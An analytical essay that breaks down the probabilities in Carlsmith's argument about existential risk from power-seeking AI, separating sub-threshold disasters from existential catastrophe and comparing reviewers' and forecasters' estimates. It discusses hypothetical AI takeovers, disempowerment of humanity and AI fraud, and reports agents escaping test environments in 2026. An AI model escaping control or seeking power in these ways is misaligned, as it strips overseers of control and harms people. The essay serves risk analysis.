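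## How outcomes below the threshold enter the probabilities

Carlsmith's figures for the six premises are 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. Each is the chance that a premise is true if all the earlier ones are, so their product, 5.1%, is the chance that all six are true. Multiplying the first four gives a 13.5% chance of a trillion dollars of damage, and including the fifth gives a 5.4% chance of reaching the threshold.

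Subtracting 5.4% from 13.5% leaves an 8.1% chance that misaligned systems do at least a trillion dollars of damage by 2070 without permanently disempowering nearly everyone. This includes the lost continent, the eight-month takeover, and the armistice with AI systems that control powerful weapons. None of these outcomes count toward the final 5.1%, because the product of the premises' probabilities covers only cases where every premise is true.

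| First premise to fail | Situation in 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nobody can affordably build APS systems | 35% |
| Second | People could build them but have no strong incentive to | 13% |
| Third | Safe APS systems aren't much harder to build than unsafe but tempting ones | 31.2% |
| Fourth | Misaligned power-seeking has done less than $1 trillion of damage | 7.3% |
| Fifth | It has done more than that, but stayed below the threshold | 8.1% |
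| Sixth | Nearly everyone has permanently lost power, but this isn't an existential catastrophe | 0.3% |
| None | Existential catastrophe | 5.1% |

In a forum discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one commenter pointed out that a 5% risk means being about 95% confident that "such a disaster" will not happen, and found this far too confident. The subtraction is right if the disaster is an existential catastrophe, but 8.1 percentage points of that 95%, about a twelfth, are trillion-dollar failures that fall below the threshold. In his appendix, Carlsmith also restates the argument in positive terms, which he loosely describes as "we'll be fine", and gets a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe, which would include a world that had lost a continent to AI.

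Some of the 8.1% could be existential catastrophes anyway, such as a short takeover that left the survivors unable to rebuild. Carlsmith's extra percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit all six premises would have to cover these. If a quarter of the 8.1% ended that way, those cases would use up both points.

A complete loss of power can also fall in the wrong row of the table. In a reply to one of his reviewers, Carlsmith imagines AI systems that build their own thriving economy and expand into space much faster than people do, without causing any "damage". People could then have almost no say in the future even though the fourth premise was false.

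### From a trillion dollars to the threshold

A trillion dollars is about 1% of what the world produces in a year. Carlsmith puts the cost of the Chernobyl disaster at about $770 billion, so a failure a third more expensive would satisfy the fourth premise. A failure as expensive as Covid-19 was for the United States could still fail to satisfy the fifth.

The trillion-dollar premise adds up the damage from all misaligned power-seeking, so many smaller failures could satisfy it together. AI fraud costing $25 billion a year would reach a trillion dollars in 40 years, perhaps without any one year standing out. The 8.1% also includes far worse cases, such as a takeover that kills a billion people and lasts a century before people end it. Carlsmith doesn't say how he would divide the 8.1% between cases like these. Two people could accept all six of his figures while one expected mostly fraud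 and the other expected regional wars.

Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy, ran into this problem when he tried to give his own figures. He didn't know whether to imagine a financial crash, a pandemic, damaged infrastructure, political unrest or a policy that slowed economic growth. Some of these would require more frightening kinds of misalignment than others, so he found it hard to assess the fourth and fifth premises separately. He would rather have skipped the fourth and estimated the chance of permanent disempowerment directly.

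His difficulty matters for the 40%, which has to be an average over all these cases. Suppose half of trillion-dollar failures are financial crashes, with a 10% chance of growing into permanent disempowerment, and half are attacks on infrastructure, with a 70% chance. The average is 40%. Someone who pictured only crashes would answer 10%, even if they agreed about how dangerous each kind of failure was.

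Carlsmith told Garfinkel that he considers two routes to disempowerment most likely. In one, a subset of AI systems gains a decisive advantage and takes nearly all power. In the other, misaligned systems around the world gain power in various ways over a short period, perhaps less than five years. He is more optimistic about slow, piecemeal losses because people would have time to notice and coordinate. If he is right, many partial losses would be contained or on their way to becoming total. A takeover that began in 2068 might still be partial at the deadline, in which case it would count as below the threshold even if it was complete by 2072.

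Incidents so far have been much lower on the scale. In 2026, AI companies disclosed that some of their agents had gotten out of test environments. The forum post *My p(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* describes AI labs and government officials hurrying to change development procedures after a recent series of loss-of-control events, and says it is too early to know whether the changes will fix the problem.

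If an escaped agent was engaged in misaligned power-seeking, any damage it did would count towards the trillion dollars. But a local, corrected escape wouldn't make the fourth premise true unless the combined damage had reached that amount, so it isn't an example of the outcomes in the 8.1%. It is still evidence about how hard these systems are to align, and could be a reason to change the figure for the third or fourth premise.

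### Moving the threshold

The last two probabilities have to change together. If counting temporary losses of power raised the fifth premise to 50%, the sixth would have to fall from 95% to 76%. Keeping it at 95% would raise the total to 6.4% by counting reversed takeovers as existential catastrophes.

| Threshold | Fifth premise | Sixth premise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2021 | 40% | 95% | 5.1% |
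| Looser, with the sixth premise adjusted | 50% | 76% | 5.1% |
| Looser, with the sixth premise unchanged | 50% | 95% | 6.4% |
| Stricter, with the sixth premise as high as possible | 30% | 100% | 4.1% |

The bottom row shows what could happen if "full disempowerment" meant that not even a handful of people kept any power. The fifth premise would then exclude catastrophes in which a few people kept some power, and no probability for the sixth premise could include them again. On Carlsmith's numbers, 38% of trillion-dollar failures end in existential catastrophe through disempowerment, so any threshold that fewer than 38% of those failures reach must exclude some catastrophes. A threshold that is slightly too loose is therefore safer than one that is slightly too strict, provided that people lower the probability of the sixth premise to account for it.

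The three-premise version in Carlsmith's appendix avoids the problem because it has no separate threshold. He gives 65% to APS systems being possible and affordable, and 35% to safe ones being much harder to build than unsafe but tempting ones. He then gives 20% to deployed misaligned systems disempowering humans on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, which he rounds to 5%. The 20% covers both whether the disempowerment happens and whether it amounts to existential catastrophe, so nobody can get 6.4% by changing one figure and forgetting the other.

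But the short version groups together all outcomes below the threshold. The 80% chance that its last step fails accounts for 18.2% of the total probability, which includes worlds where unsafe systems never caused any trouble, worlds with a trillion dollars of damage, and worlds where people lost a continent. The short version is fine for estimating existential risk, but someone planning for serious AI disasters needs the long one.

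The long version may have its own bias. In the comments on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Garfinkel wrote that his figures multiplied to 0.4%, although he would have predicted closer to a couple of per cent, and he suspected that the number of steps had pulled the result down. Another commenter merged the last three premises because separating them hadn't helped. Carlsmith's total doesn't rise when he uses fewer steps, but this is weak evidence against a bias because he tried to keep his figures consistent.

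### What a higher total would mean

Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, but he didn't publish new figures for the individual premises in the report. When he discussed the numbers again in October 2023, in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he had moved somewhat toward the much lower estimates of a group of forecasters, but he again gave no new figures for the premises.

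So the higher total doesn't show how likely he thinks failures below the threshold are. Suppose he kept the first four figures but doubled the fifth to 80%, because he thought people were worse at containing disasters. The total would be 10.3%, and the chance of a trillion-dollar failure that stayed below the threshold would fall from 8.1% to 2.7%. If he instead thought there would be more disasters to contain, he might double the chance of reaching a trillion dollars of damage, to 27%, and keep the last two figures. The total would also be 10.3%, but the chance of a failure below the threshold would rise to 16.2%.

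The same thing happens if someone decides that the first premise is already true and leaves the other estimates unchanged. The chance of existential catastrophe rises from 5.1% to 7.9%, and the chance of a failure below the threshold rises from 8.1% to 12.5%. The second increase is larger, but someone who tracked only the total would miss it.

Carlsmith puts little weight on the exact numbers. His overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high figures for the premises.

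### Whether everyone had the same threshold in mind

Reviewers who gave different figures for the fifth premise may not have been estimating the same thing. Garfinkel asked Carlsmith to clarify what counted as disempowerment. He was sure that extinction counted, and so did AI governments that imprisoned or severely persecuted people, but he was unsure about much else. Carlsmith replied that those were close to the main cases he had in mind. He also wanted to include people who were simply deprived of resources or opportunities, especially on a cosmic scale, but he was inclined to exclude a world where people could still direct large amounts of resources as they wished.

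The reply suggests that Carlsmith's 40% estimate includes futures in which people live comfortably but get almost none of the resources beyond Earth. A reviewer who took disempowerment to mean something like prison camps would have left those futures out of their own estimate.

Aschenbrenner explicitly used a different threshold. He gave the fifth premise 20%, mostly counting catastrophic disempowerment and excluding cases where the AI systems were only subtly misaligned. He said that if he had counted the subtler cases, he would have given the sixth premise less than the 50% he did. That 50% may discount the subtler cases a second time. If every case in his 20% was an existential catastrophe, the sixth premise should be 100%, and his total would be 1% instead of 0.5%. A figure below 100% could still be right, because he also thought AI systems might have better values than people.

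Comparing people's products of the fifth and sixth premises' probabilities is a simple way to check how much of their disagreement comes from different thresholds. A looser threshold raises the probability of the fifth premise and lowers that of the sixth, so the product should stay about the same unless someone's threshold is so strict that it excludes real catastrophes.

| Respondent | Fifth premise | Sixth premise | Product |
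|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 40% | 95% | 38% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 75% | 22.5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Thorstad | 0.5% | 98% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters, first medians | 13.5% | 76.5% | 10.3% |
| Superforecasters, May 2023 medians | 5% | 40% | 2% |

The reviewers' products are very different, so they probably disagreed about more than the meaning of the premise. Thorstad's pair of probabilities could reflect his doubts about permanence, but it could just as easily reflect a very strict threshold that few cases reach, with nearly all of those being catastrophic.

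Superforecasters are people with strong records of predicting events, mostly in politics and economics over short periods. The forecasting company Good Judgment had 21 of them review the report individually. They then discussed the questions as a group with others who had joined, and everyone could update their answers until May 2023. The medians for both premises fell. A change in how they understood the threshold should have moved the two medians in opposite directions, so it can't fully explain why both fell.

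A few answers look like more basic misunderstandings. One superforecaster gave 15% for the fifth premise, 10% for the sixth and 15% for the whole argument, although their six figures multiply to only 0.4%. For the fifth premise, they may have estimated the overall chance of disempowerment instead of the chance given a trillion dollars of damage. If so, multiplying that 15% by the earlier figures would count the same doubts twice.

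The superforecasters' figures imply a higher chance of a trillion-dollar failure below the threshold than Carlsmith's do, even though their chance of disempowerment was about a tenth of his. Carlsmith calculates that their medians multiply to about a 10% chance of a trillion dollars of damage, a 0.5% chance of full disempowerment and a 0.2% chance of existential catastrophe. (Their median for the whole argument, which they gave separately, was 1%.) His own chance of a trillion dollars of damage was 13.5%. Subtracting the chance of disempowerment leaves almost 10% for trillion-dollar failures below the threshold on their figures and 8.1% on his.

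### Other forecasts with other thresholds

Comparisons between studies can mix thresholds too. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, about half of them superforecasters, to estimate various catastrophic risks. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. In a summary written with the institute, Hadshar lists these figures next to Carlsmith's estimate of the chance of a trillion dollars of damage, which the summary rounds to 14%.

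The experts' 12% is for the deaths of a tenth of humanity, over 800 million people, whereas Carlsmith's similar figure is for a trillion dollars of damage, which needn't kill anyone. The summary also puts his 5% for existential catastrophe next to forecasts of AI reducing the population below 5,000, which the median expert put at 3% by 2100 and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Notes to the summary explain the differences in definition, but readers can easily compare the figures without reading the notes.

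| Outcome caused by misaligned power-seeking | $1 trillion of damage | More than 10% of people die within five years | Carlsmith's fifth premise | Fewer than 5,000 people left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud that costs $2 trillion before people stop it | Yes | No | No | No |
| An eight-month takeover that kills a billion people | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A comfortable population that never regains any say | Not necessarily | No | Yes | No |
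| Rapid extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Different measures also rank the outcomes differently by severity. The eight-month takeover meets the threshold for deaths but not the one in the fifth premise, while the reverse is true of the comfortable population. No fixed conversion could therefore turn a forecast of deaths into a forecast of disempowerment.

Different deadlines also make the estimates harder to compare. The superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's argument gave a 1% chance to the whole argument, which has a 2070 deadline and does not assume that advanced AI will arrive. They also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200, assuming that artificial general intelligence exists by 2070. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* found that sceptics and people worried about AI disagreed less when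 they considered longer periods. Part of the disagreement about 2070 may therefore be about when a disaster would happen. A partial loss of control in 2070 that became total in 2100 would count towards the 8.1% under Carlsmith's deadline, but towards the final estimate under a later one.
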